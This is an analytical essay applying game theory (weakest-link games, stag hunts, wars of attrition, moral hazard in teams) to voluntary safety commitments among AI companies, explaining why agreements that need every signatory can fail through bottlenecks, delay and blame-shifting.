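# Coordination failures in voluntary commitments where every signatory must deliver

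## What it means for signatories to depend on one another

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state to do something that no law requires. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made a number of them, for example to test new models for dangerous capabilities and to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. A signatory is a party that has publicly joined such a commitment. Some commitments promise a joint result that depends on every signatory, so they can fail even when nearly all of them keep their word.

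These promises are interdependent because their value or binding force depends on what the other signatories do. Sometimes the text itself creates the dependence. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic leaves room to lower a required safeguard if another developer passes a capability threshold without that safeguard. More often, the text doesn't mention the other signatories, and the dependence comes from how the benefit is produced.

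### Parallel, threshold and all-or-nothing promises

Suppose six AI companies each promise to publish the results of the safety tests they run on their own models. If one publishes nothing, readers still have five sets of results, and each set is about as useful as before. These are parallel promises, meaning that each has value alone and breaking one loses roughly the value that promise would have added.

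In a common system for reporting AI incidents, companies make threshold promises, which produce a benefit only once the number of contributors, or the total they contribute, reaches a certain level. An analyst could learn little about faults that recur across the industry from two companies' reports, but could learn a good deal from a dozen, and the absence of a thirteenth would hardly matter.

A joint slowdown of AI development comes closest to an all-or-nothing promise, which fails if any one party fails. If five of the six frontier companies slow down and the sixth does not, the sixth can take their customers and build the system the others thought it was too early to build.

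Whether promises are parallel or interdependent has more to do with their purpose than their wording. Promises to publish test results are parallel for a customer choosing one product, who can use each set of results without the others. But an official who wants to rank all six models by risk needs every set. Signatories to the same text can therefore disagree in good faith about how much one absence matters.

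### Sum, minimum and best-of

Economists drew similar distinctions when studying public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone whether or not they contributed. They usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983) added two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, so any one person can limit the total. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest contribution, as when the community needs only one success and anyone might achieve it.

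Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways in which contributions *x*₁ to *xₙ* can combine. If the builders' efforts add up to the strength of a single wall, the joint result is the sum, *x*₁ + … + *xₙ*. If the wall's height varies and its lowest point decides whether the defence holds, the result is the minimum, min(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*). If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the result is the maximum, max(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*).

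The outcome of parallel promises depends roughly on the sum of what signatories contribute, while the outcome of all-or-nothing promises depends on the smallest contribution. A threshold promise also depends on the sum, but the outcome jumps when the sum reaches a set level. If reaching that level takes every signatory, the promise becomes all-or-nothing. The best-of rule, under which the outcome depends on the best single contribution, fits a search for a new safety technique, because once one company finds and publishes it, everyone has it. Such agreements seldom fail because one signatory doesn't take part.

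The rule for combining efforts also determines whose motivation matters. In Varian's model, each party gains a value *v* if the system works and bears a cost *c* for each unit of effort. If reliability depends on the sum of efforts, the party with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work and the rest free-ride. If it depends on the minimum effort, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. When members' costs differ, each newcomer therefore makes the system more reliable under the sum, since the newcomer may have a lower cost than any existing member, but less reliable under the minimum, since the newcomer may have a higher one. If the parties are identical, group size doesn't affect reliability under either rule. Recruiting more signatories is thus sound advice for parallel promises but doubtful advice when every signatory must deliver.

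Free-riding means gaining from others' contributions while withholding one's own. Hirshleifer found that the resulting shortfall in contributions is smaller under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are summed, and larger under best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, later confirmed this ordering in experiments where players moved in turn. Free-riding is weaker under the weakest-link rule because a party that contributes less than the others also lowers its own benefit. The problem in a weakest-link game is instead that nobody gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor, so a group can settle at almost any level, including a very low one.

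Real agreements rarely sit at the extremes. Cornes (2007) analyses the "weaker-link" cases in between, where a low contribution hurts the total more than a high one helps it, but does not determine the total alone. A slowdown by AI labs may not be all-or-nothing either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that each start with a 50% research share, in an industry whose risk is 75%. If one lab alone slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals reduce their research shares only to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

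### Coordination problems and free-riding

A signatory may be willing to deliver but hold back because it is unsure that the others will, which is a coordination problem. Or it may prefer to hold back even if it is certain that the others will deliver.

Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, uses rowing boats to distinguish the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, two men sit side by side with one oar each. A man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, so each wants to row only if the other does. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a deer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and have no great reason to hurry across. Either can move the boat alone, and each would rather the other did the rowing.

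The payoffs in the two tables come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), with signatories in place of hunters and prisoners. Each number is what signatory A receives.

| Coordination problem | B delivers | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | 4 | 0 |
| A holds back | 3 | 3 |

| Free-riding | B delivers | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | 3 | 1 |
| A holds back | 4 | 2 |

In the coordination problem, A should do whatever B does. If A thinks B will deliver with probability *p*, delivering earns A an average of 4*p* points and holding back earns 3, so A delivers once *p* exceeds 75%. In the free-riding table, A gains one point by holding back, whatever B does, so A's confidence in B makes no difference. Both then hold back and get 2 points each, when they would have got 3 each by delivering.

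More signatories make the coordination problem harder. Skyrms cites Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow while a thousand cannot, and adds that the problem of trust is "multiplied" if everyone must cooperate. The table shows how much harder it gets when the payoffs stay the same but A earns the 4 only if every other signatory delivers. If A judges each one separately, it needs about 94% confidence in each of five partners, and 98% in each of fifteen.

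The remedy depends on whether the problem is coordination or free-riding. In a coordination problem, the signatories need good evidence that the others will deliver, not punishment. That evidence might come from visible progress, a common date, or a promise that binds only once enough others have made it. It is useless against free-riding, because A holds back even when it is sure B will deliver. Stopping free-riding takes a penalty or reward that changes the payoffs. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies treaties, argues that leaving the parties to themselves in a prisoner's dilemma played once is fatal to the collective good. In a later talk, Barrett (2016) called the international system very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and suggested using it for coordination.

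Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put both games into one condition. An AI company that expects its rival to develop responsibly with probability *p* will do so itself if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both act responsibly, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. Trust raises *p*. Other measures work on the payoffs: larger shared gains, smaller losses for a company left cooperating alone, less to win by cheating, a worse outcome when everyone cheats. Askell and colleagues also note an asymmetry. Any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would solve the stag hunt as well, but only some of those that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. Where the diagnosis is in doubt, then, enforcement is the safer guess, if anyone can supply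 it.

Repetition can turn a free-riding problem into a problem of trust. Skyrms takes the free-riding table and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. A signatory that delivers until its partner fails, then stops for good, earns 7.5 against a partner that does the same and 4 against one that never delivers. A signatory that never delivers earns 7 and 5 against the same two partners. Conditional delivery is now the best reply to a partner that also delivers conditionally, but a signatory unsure of its partner earns more on average by choosing it only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the partner will do the same.

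*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety risks as games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These classifications are modelling choices, not measurements of what any company wants. Mengesha sees two reasons for AI companies to hold back. The company that slows down bears the burden of precaution while the benefits spread across many others, and uncertainty about how others will respond makes each company less confident that joint action will happen. Barrett, in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, found the same mixture behind the Paris Agreement, where countries are tempted to free-ride and may also be unwilling to cut emissions without assurance that others will. A company's conduct alone rarely reveals its motive, because a company that fears acting alone and one that means to free-ride both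 hold back, and the free-rider has good reason to claim that it is afraid.

### Bottlenecks, delay and blame-shifting

Agreements that need every signatory to deliver tend to fail in three ways, often together. One is a bottleneck, a signatory or shared resource whose lateness holds up the joint result. For example, five companies may have handed over their models for a common test while the sixth is still arguing about access, or all six may have handed over their models and found that only one laboratory can run the test.

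Signatories can miss a deadline even when none of them refuses to deliver. In the coordination table, a signatory that delivers alone gets the worst payoff, 0, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first.

Blame-shifting means attributing one's own failure to other signatories, partners or circumstances. It is easier when results are joint, because outsiders can see that a test never took place but not who was late. It is not always dishonest. Askell and colleagues observe that a company may fall short without intending to, and that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it.

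In Varian's analysis of legal liability, the rule that works depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When the result depends on the sum of their efforts, a court can charge the whole loss to the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, without establishing what each party did. When the result depends on the smallest effort, that rule fails because a party that can count on full compensation has no reason to make an effort, and if it makes none, the joint result is zero. The court must instead set a standard of care and charge whoever fell below it, which requires knowing what each party did.

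### The arithmetic of needing everyone

An agreement that needs every signatory to deliver can fail even when all of them act in good faith. If each signatory has a 90% chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 53% for six signatories (0.9⁶) and 19% for sixteen (0.9¹⁶). If the promises were instead parallel, with each signatory's delivery producing its own share of the benefit, both groups would secure 90% of the benefit on average. For an all-or-nothing agreement to have a 90% chance of success, each signatory would have to be 98.3% reliable in a group of six and 99.3% reliable in a group of sixteen.

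Waiting times stretch in a similar way. Suppose that each signatory takes one month on average, with independent and exponentially distributed times, which means that a signatory that has not yet finished is as likely to finish tomorrow as it was on the first day. With six at work, the first finishes after a sixth of a month on average. The next takes a further fifth, then a quarter, and so on, until the last one left takes a whole month more:

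1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.45 months.

With sixteen signatories, the same calculation gives 3.4 months for the whole group to deliver, even though the typical signatory delivers within its month.

Both calculations assume that signatories fail independently, but signatories of one agreement often share suppliers, regulators and market conditions. If a common cause stops all of them or none, the chance that all six deliver rises from 53% to 90%. If their failures never coincide, it falls to 40%. In an intermediate case, there is a 5% chance of a shock that stops everyone, and independent failures make up the rest of each signatory's 10% chance of failing. All six then deliver with probability 69%, and all sixteen with probability 40%. Positive correlation therefore helps an agreement that needs everybody, but it also means that when one signatory fails, the others are less likely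 to be there to cover for it. If signatories hold back because they have seen another do so, however, their reliability is below 0.9, and the calculation has to start from that lower number.

Shared resources can also lengthen the wait. If all six companies queue for a single evaluator who takes a month on average for each, the last company finishes after six months instead of 2.45. With sixteen companies, the last finishes after sixteen months.

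Several kinds of evidence help show how far actual agreements behave like this. Game theory can show what follows from given motives, but not which motives a company has. Laboratory experiments and simulations test behaviour under controlled conditions, but with small stakes. Treaties and industry alliances had real stakes, but there are few of them and no two are alike. Audits compare what AI companies pledged with what outsiders can see of their conduct. Three cases from 2026, on slowing development, sharing evaluations and reporting incidents, are the most directly relevant, but they have had the least time to produce results.

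## Game theory of bottlenecks, delay and blame

Suppose six AI companies agree to run a common safety test on their models, and the test protects the public only as well as the least thorough company carries it out. Each company chooses how much effort to put in. This is a weakest-link game, also called a minimum-effort game, the simplest model of a bottleneck.

### The bottleneck: many equilibria, most of them bad

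Each company *i* earns

*a* · min(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*) − *b* · *eᵢ*,

where *eᵢ* is its own effort, *a* is what it gains when the lowest effort in the group rises by one unit, and *b* is what a unit of its own effort costs. Since *a* is larger than *b*, all of them do better if all of them do more. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, six companies that each put in 10 units earn 10 apiece, and six that each put in 1 unit earn 1 apiece.

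A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. In this game, any level of effort is an equilibrium if every company chooses it. If everyone puts in 4 units, a company that goes up to 5 loses *b* and gains nothing, because the minimum is still 4. A company that goes down to 3 saves *b* but lowers the minimum and so loses *a*, which is larger. The same is true at 10 units and at 1, so a group can get stuck at a very low level.

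Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, point out that the equilibria in this argument don't depend on the number of players, or on the cost of effort as long as *b* stays below *a*. Two companies with a cheap test and sixteen with an expensive one therefore have the same equilibria. Few people would expect them to behave the same way, and in Goeree and Holt's experiments effort fell when its cost rose. To explain that, the theory needs to account for how unsure the players are of each other.

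Take just two effort levels, one unit apart, and call the higher one delivering. Delivering costs *b* for certain and brings in *a* only if every other company delivers too. If a company puts the chance of that at *q*, delivering pays when *q* is above *b*/*a*. If it thinks each of the *n* − 1 others will deliver with probability *p*, independently, then *q* is *pⁿ⁻¹* and the condition becomes

*p* > (*b*/*a*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

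The table gives the confidence that a company needs in each of the others.

| Cost of delivering, *b*/*a* | One other | Five others | Fifteen others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The bottom row is the stag hunt of the previous section. The columns show that lower delivery costs help a pair a great deal but a large group only a little. If the cost ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the confidence needed drops by 40 percentage points with one partner and by about 10 with fifteen. The figures also assume that each company's delivery is independent of the others'. A company that expects the others either all to deliver or all to fail, for example because they all depend on one regulator's decision, needs only *q* > *b*/*a*, however many they are.

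Doubt can stop an agreement that every party wants. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) write in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* that believing someone else will make the minimum investment is enough to justify making it oneself. At a cost ratio of 0.5, a company that is 85% sure that each of its five partners will deliver holds back. If the partners can work this out, they have to lower their estimate of the chance that the company will deliver, and then they hold back too.

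The thresholds are tipping points, not forecasts of how often companies will deliver. A group just above the threshold moves towards full delivery, and a group just below it moves towards none. If everyone delivered with exactly the threshold probability, nobody would have a reason to change, so this is also an equilibrium. But in this equilibrium effort rises when it becomes more expensive, an odd property that Goeree and Holt note in the two-party game.

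### Which equilibrium a group ends up in

One way of choosing among the equilibria uses a potential function. This is a single number for the whole group which, whenever one party changes its choice, changes by exactly as much as that party's own payoff. Monderer and Shapley developed the general theory in 1996, and Goeree and Holt apply it to the weakest-link game. With the payoffs above, the potential is

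*V* = *a* · min(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*) − *b* · (*e*₁ + … + *eₙ*).

To check this, suppose one company changes its effort. The minimum may change and that company's cost does, but no other company's cost changes, so *V* changes by what that company gains or loses. If every company puts in the same effort *e*, the potential *V* is (*a* − *nb*)*e*, which is highest at maximum effort when *b*/*a* is below 1/*n* and at minimum effort when *b*/*a* is above 1/*n*. This threshold is 0.5 for two companies, 0.17 for six and 0.06 for sixteen. A cost ratio of 0.5 is therefore exactly at the threshold for two companies but well above it for six, so with six companies the potential is highest at minimum effort.

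Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, use noise to explain why a group would end up maximising *V*, even though *V* counts everybody's costs but only one company's benefit and nobody is trying to raise it. They assume that players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. With such noise the game has only one equilibrium, which maximises the expected potential plus a term for randomness. As the noise shrinks to nothing, behaviour converges on the outcome that maximises the potential. Their *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* describes how players could reach the equilibrium without knowing what *V* is. They nudge their choices towards whatever gives a higher payoff, with random errors, and this process is stable in every game that has a potential.

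The fraction 1/*n* also follows from the confidence calculation. A company that has no idea how reliable the others are might treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its estimate of the chance that all *n* − 1 others deliver is then the average of *pⁿ⁻¹*, which is exactly 1/*n*, so it delivers only if *b*/*a* is below 1/*n*. With five others, the estimated chance of joint success is one in six if the company itself delivers.

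Players don't need to reason much to produce this result. Li, Cong and Wang (2018), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*, modelled a population whose members play the game in pairs, copy those who do well and occasionally switch effort levels at random. The most common effort was in the upper half of the range when the cost ratio was below one half, and in the lower half when it was above. This is the same threshold that the potential gives for two players. But when the population was divided into many groups whose members played only with each other, high effort could survive at cost ratios above one half, because high-effort players clustered.

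I would be wrong to read 1/*n* as a law of behaviour, since it is a limiting case for small errors.

With larger errors, efforts spread out between the extremes. Players may also choose prominent actions more often than the payoffs warrant, as Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) assume in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They don't study voluntary agreements, but a pledge that names a specific standard might make that standard prominent, and a group could then do better than the 1/*n* rule implies.

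So far the companies have been identical. If their cost ratios differ, the potential favours high effort when the ratios add up to less than 1. Six companies with a ratio of 0.15 each meet this condition, with a sum of 0.9. If one of them has a ratio of 0.5 instead, the sum is 1.25 and the group falls to the lowest effort. Companies may also differ in how much they know about each other's conduct. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) models a large population in which each player judges the others by a random sample of their behaviour. The population settles on one action if all the samples are the same size, but if some players see very few others and some see many, it can remain split indefinitely between players who deliver and players who hold back. A dozen companies are not a large population, but a newcomer that knows one rival's conduct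 and an incumbent that knows everyone's could well draw opposite conclusions.

Companies may not know each other's payoffs either. Suppose that any signatory might secretly have delivery costs that exceed its benefits, and that all the others deliver. At a cost ratio of 0.5, a 13% chance that each partner is such a signatory is enough to stop a group of six companies from delivering, and a 4.5% chance is enough to stop a group of sixteen. Private information doesn't remove the multiple equilibria. *Coordinating under incomplete information* (Asheim and Yoo, 2007) shows that the game still has a largest and a smallest one. *Coordinating with Incomplete Information* (Li, 2023) uses the game's potential to predict that hidden payoffs lower effort in the short run but make little difference once players have settled down.

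### Delay: who goes first

The first company to open its model to an outside evaluator has to work out the procedure, and any flaws the evaluator finds will be the only ones in the news. Let *k* be the extra loss from going first, and *w* be what each company loses for every month that nobody has started. Once one company has gone first, the others can follow without losing *k*. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

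To find the expected delay, suppose that each of *n* identical companies has the same constant chance per month, *λ*, of making the first move. A company that puts off its move for a short time *t* loses *wt*. It saves *k* if one of the *n* − 1 others moves in the meantime, which happens with probability (*n* − 1)*λt*. In equilibrium the two must balance, or every company would move at once or none would:

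*w* = (*n* − 1)*λk*, so *λ* = *w*/((*n* − 1)*k*).

The chance per month that somebody moves is *n* times *λ*, and the average delay is one divided by that:

*k*(*n* − 1)/(*nw*).

If going first costs as much as six months of waiting (*k*/*w* = 6), the average delay is 3 months for two companies, 5 for six and 5.6 for sixteen. The time each company is prepared to hold out grows much faster, from an average of 6 months in a pair to 30 in a group of six. The average delay in the group of six is only 5 months because any of the companies may move first. There is a 9% chance that none of the six has moved after a year.

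All this waiting is wasted. A company that is indifferent between waiting and going first must expect to lose *k* either way. Six companies can therefore expect to lose 36 company-months' worth in total, 30 from waiting and 6 from the first move. They would have lost only 6 if one had gone immediately. The delay also adds to the time needed to deliver. If the first company delivers on the day it moves, and the other five then take a month each on average as in the previous section, the group needs 7.3 months instead of 2.45.

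The game also has equilibria with no delay. If everyone expects a particular company to go first, and that company knows nobody else will, it does best to move at once. Any of the six could be that company, and they wait because nothing settles which one it is.

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed the case in which each party knows its own cost of acting but not the others'. In their equilibrium, parties with higher costs wait longer, so the one with the lowest cost goes first. That is the right party, but it still moves late, and the length of the delay depends on the range of possible costs. The table compares three cases in which the average cost of going first equals the cost of six months of waiting. In the two cases with private costs, every value in the range is equally likely.

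| First-mover cost, in months of waiting | Two companies | Six | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6, known to all | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Between 4 and 8, private | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Between 0 and 12, private | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The familiar claim that larger groups wait longer is true only under some conditions. As the group grows, the delay approaches the lowest cost of going first that any company could have. If that cost could be close to zero, a large group is likely to contain a company with almost no cost, and it starts quickly. If going first is expensive for every company, adding members lengthens the wait.

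When companies' costs of going first differ and everyone knows them, the company with the lower cost can be less likely to go first. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, finds that the weaker player behaves "tougher" and is more likely to win. Suppose going first is as bad for company A as 3 months of waiting, and as bad for company B as 9 months. To keep A willing to wait, B must move at a rate of 1/3 a month, and to keep B willing, A must move at a rate of 1/9. A therefore goes first only a quarter of the time, even though going first is only a third as bad for A as for B. Wang also shows that this kind of equilibrium may not exist with three or more players. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, find that equilibria that leave the timing to chance disappear once payoffs fluctuate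 randomly and the players' payoffs from giving up differ. The formula above is best read as describing similar companies with nothing to tell them apart.

Parties may wait to learn from others as well as to avoid the burden of moving first. In a model by Wagner (2018), *Who goes first?*, parties delay an investment to learn from the experience of whoever makes it before them. An AI company might likewise want to see how an evaluator treats a rival's secrets. *Coordination via Delay*, by Brandenburger, Jin and Zhou, studies a coordination game in which players may either take the safe option immediately or wait. A player who passes up the safe option signals an intention to cooperate later, and the others can act on that. This works only if the others can see that the player had an early chance to take the safe option and didn't. A company that has neither delivered nor withdrawn from an agreement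 sends a much weaker signal if it loses nothing by staying.

*Preemption Contests Between Groups*, by Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg, models groups competing for a prize, which goes to the group whose member is first to take a costly action. In the model, more competition between groups shortens the delay before someone acts, but a member with given costs is more reluctant to act in a larger group.

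### Procrastination on shared work

A war of attrition ends with a single act, but building a shared test suite or an incident database takes many contributions, and partners may keep delaying long after someone has started.

In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) model partners who take turns paying towards a project until they have covered its cost. The payments are sunk, so partners cannot get them back. The game has only one equilibrium path, and on it the partners may leave unfinished a project that is worth more than it costs. Each partner decides what to pay based on how much remains to be paid, not on who paid before, so a generous early payment does not oblige the others to contribute. In a second version of the game, partners pay only if and when their pledges cover the full cost. This change makes the outcome efficient, and many of the remedies for failed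 commitments build on it.

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) models a joint project in which partners can't see how hard the others are working and don't know whether the project will succeed or how long it will take. Partners free-ride by doing less, and they also procrastinate. Effort declines over time but never stops completely, and the expected delay grows with the number of partners.

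Partners procrastinate because they can learn from each other's failures. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a reliable test for some dangerous capability can be built. They then do enough work to have a 50% chance of finding one if it can be built, and find nothing. Their confidence should drop to 67% (0.4/0.6). Each partner therefore has reason to let the others go first, since their work will either solve the problem or make it look less worth solving.

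*Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) shows that past effort can reduce or worsen free-riding, depending on the kind of project. On some projects, each bit of work makes the next more likely to succeed, as when engineers assemble a database to a known design. Past effort then encourages more effort and at least partly offsets free-riding. On projects where a lack of success is discouraging, past effort makes free-riding worse. In both cases the partners do too little overall. Suppose that, close to the deadline, the cost of effort rises with its square and each unit of effort has the same chance of success. Each partner works until its marginal cost equals its own gain, but the best outcome for the group requires it to count everyone's gain. With six partners, each therefore does one-sixth of what would be best for the group.

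Külpmann also finds that effort surges just before the deadline, even in the schedule that would be best for the team, because partners have to fit the remaining work into fewer days as time runs out. A burst of activity in the last week is therefore poor evidence that a signatory had been shirking.

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, deadlines help, but better monitoring may not. But in *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) find that when the deadline is far off, partners who have had no success free-ride on the rest. As it approaches, partners who have succeeded stop saying so, because they want the others to keep trying. Anyone setting a date for a joint evaluation would have to allow for both problems. In *Projects and Team Dynamics*, Georgiadis (2014) finds that members work harder the closer a project is to completion, which suggests that joint work is most likely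 to stall early on. In an early version of their paper, Hörner and Bonatti (2009) report that asymmetries between partners lengthen the expected time to completion.

In most of these game-theoretic models, one partner's work can substitute for another's, so the models fit the tools that signatories build together better than the part each must deliver on its own. If only company six can hand over its model, the other five cannot do that work for it, so company six cannot leave the work to them.

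### Blame when only the joint result is visible

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is the standard analysis of groups whose members' efforts are hidden. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) describes the problem as how to pay team members who can observe only the team's total output, not each other's effort.

Suppose six partners share the proceeds of their work equally, and each unit of effort costs 1 and adds 2 to the total. The group gains from every unit, but the partner who supplies it gets back only 1/3 (2 divided by 6), so nobody works. Changing the shares doesn't solve this. To work as hard as the group would like, each partner has to receive the full value of what its last unit of effort adds, and paying all six the full value would take six times as much as there is.

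Free-riding is less of a problem when the result depends on the weakest link. Suppose that six units of effort, one from each partner, produce 12 together, and that five produce nothing. An equal share is then 2, which is worth more than the one unit of effort each partner puts in, and a partner that holds back loses its share along with everyone else's. A partner that trusts the rest therefore has no reason to free-ride. The confidence problem remains, as does the difficulty of telling who was at fault.

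An outsider can solve the incentive problem in Holmström's setting by rewarding the whole group if it meets its target and penalising it if it doesn't. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) calls this outsider a "budget breaker". But Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that such a scheme gives the right incentives when partners are risk-neutral, but not in general when they are risk-averse. Collective penalties also create a new weakest-link game, because a partner that expects another to fail also expects to be penalised whatever it does, and so has no reason to make the effort.

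To see how little a joint result reveals, return to the six signatories of the previous section, each of which independently fails 10% of the time, so that their common test falls through 47% of the time. Suppose that outsiders see only whether the test went ahead. After a failure, the probability that any given company was at fault is

0.10/0.47 = 21%.

Outsiders suspect all six companies equally, so a company that knows it didn't deliver is under no more suspicion than one that delivered early. If it denies responsibility, an outsider with no other evidence should think it 79% likely to be telling the truth. The chance that a given company had failed to deliver would be 53% with two companies and 12% with sixteen, barely above the 10% that outsiders assumed to begin with.

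Repetition does not help either. If the same six companies try again every year and outsiders see only joint results, all six end up with identical records. Prior reputation shifts blame, though not always fairly. If one company is known to fail 30% of the time, suspicion of it after a joint failure is 51%, and suspicion of each of the others falls to 17%. A normally reliable company that fails can therefore escape some of the blame, because outsiders suspect the less reliable one.

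Penalties are also weaker incentives when only the joint result is visible. Suppose every signatory pays a fine whenever the joint result fails. A company that doesn't deliver pays for certain, but a company that does deliver still pays 41% of the time, because one of the other five may have failed. Delivering therefore reduces a company's expected fine by only 59%, and by only 21% in a group of sixteen. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, reach the more general conclusion that when only joint output is visible, small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones.

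If individual monitoring is accurate, suspicion of each company goes to 100% or to zero, and the whole fine falls on whoever failed. Even a fallible check has most of this effect. Suppose an auditor spots 90% of failures and wrongly accuses 5% of the companies that delivered. After a joint failure, an adverse finding raises suspicion of that company from 21% to 83%, and a clean one lowers it to 3%.

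*How to share it out* (2017) shows that a noisy ranking of the members' efforts is enough to solve Holmström's problem. The auditor may therefore need to find out only who did less, without measuring how much less. Holmström explains in a 1981 working paper that setting members against each other is worthwhile only for the information it brings out.

What the auditor looks at also matters. Rauh (2018) distinguishes monitoring a worker's effort, which catches those who shirk, from monitoring output, which also punishes the unlucky. A company that prepared its model on time but then found that the evaluator had no free staff has failed on output, not effort. Outsiders who see only that the company's part is missing can't tell whether its excuse is honest.

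After a joint failure, companies that delivered can narrow the list of suspects by proving that they did their part. Suppose that three of six companies publish convincing evidence of this, and that outsiders infer nothing from the others' silence. The probability that any given one of the other three failed rises from 21% to 37%. If a fourth company publishes such evidence, the probability rises to 53% for each of the remaining two, and if a fifth does, the sixth must have failed. This depends on the evidence being cheap to produce and hard to fake, and on the companies being free to publish it.

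### When a laggard profits

So far, the assumption has been that a company that does not do its part gains nothing from the others' restraint. This is reasonable for a common test but doubtful for a joint slowdown.

If a company that holds back in the earlier weakest-link game (*a* = 2, *b* = 1, two effort levels) earns an extra *g* when all the others deliver, delivering is the better choice only if *q* exceeds *b*/(*a* − *g*). The extra payoff therefore raises the confidence a company needs in each partner.

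| Laggard's gain, *g* | One other | Five others | Fifteen others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| more than 1 | never | never | never |

When *g* exceeds *a* − *b*, which is 1 here, the coordination problem becomes a free-rider problem, and a company won't deliver even if it is certain its rivals will. If *g* is larger than *a*, reassurance backfires, because the surer a company is that its rivals will deliver, the more it expects to gain by breaking the agreement.

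One such company is enough to make all six hold back. The other five may not want to profit from anyone's restraint, but if they know the sixth will hold back, they have no chance of a joint result and hold back too. How much a laggard gains depends on facts outside the theory, and the gain may be small. In the model of racing labs described in the previous section, when one lab slowed down, its rivals also cut their research somewhat.

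Profits from lagging also lengthen the war of attrition. If a company recovers half its monthly cost of delay by staying unbound, *w* halves and the average wait for six companies doubles from 5 months to 10. If it recovers the full cost, no company has a reason to go first.

Companies also have more reason to shift blame when outsiders can see only the joint result. Suppose that a company's loss of reputation is proportional to how strongly outsiders suspect it of failing to deliver, and reaches *R* when they are certain. In an agreement among six companies, one that delivers can expect to lose 9% of *R* because of failures by the other five, and one that holds back can expect to lose 21%. Holding back therefore adds about an eighth of *R* to its expected loss, whereas under individual monitoring it would add all of *R*. With sixteen companies, it adds about a fortieth. A company that means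 to profit from the others' restraint thus has a good reason to join the agreement, praise it in public, and oppose any clause that would let outsiders see who delivered.

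## Game theory of conditions, stages and fallback rules

Signatories can write rules into an agreement that change what each of them gains or risks by delivering. The examples below use two versions of an agreement among six AI companies, each of which chooses an effort from 0 to 10. In the weakest-link version, as before, a company's payoff is twice the lowest effort in the group minus its own effort. In the free-riding version, each unit of effort lowers the contributing company's payoff by 1 but adds 0.4 to the payoff of all six companies, whatever the others do. A company that contributes alone therefore loses 0.6 per unit, but if all six contribute a unit, each gains 1.4.

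### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if named others act, with a stated test of whether they have. Gudmundsson and Hougaard model each company's promise as a reaction function, a rule that fixes the company's effort for every combination of efforts by the others. They have in mind smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make payments automatically and that nobody can change after launch. An outcome can come about only if it is a fixed point, meaning that each company's effort is what its own rule prescribes given the efforts of the rest.

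For weakest-link games, they single out the promise to match the lowest effort among the others. They prove that it is the only promise with two properties they consider reasonable. The first is that a company does at least as well by matching the minimum as by adopting whatever rule the other companies might all share. The second is that a company reacts the same way to situations that make no difference to its own payoff. If the lowest effort among its partners is 4, for instance, it doesn't matter to the company whether the rest put in 4 or 10.

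Matching is also safe, because a company that never exceeds its partners' lowest effort can't waste effort. In the previous section, a company in a group of six needed to be 87% sure of each partner before it delivered. With a binding promise to match, it can offer the full 10 units without being sure of any of them.

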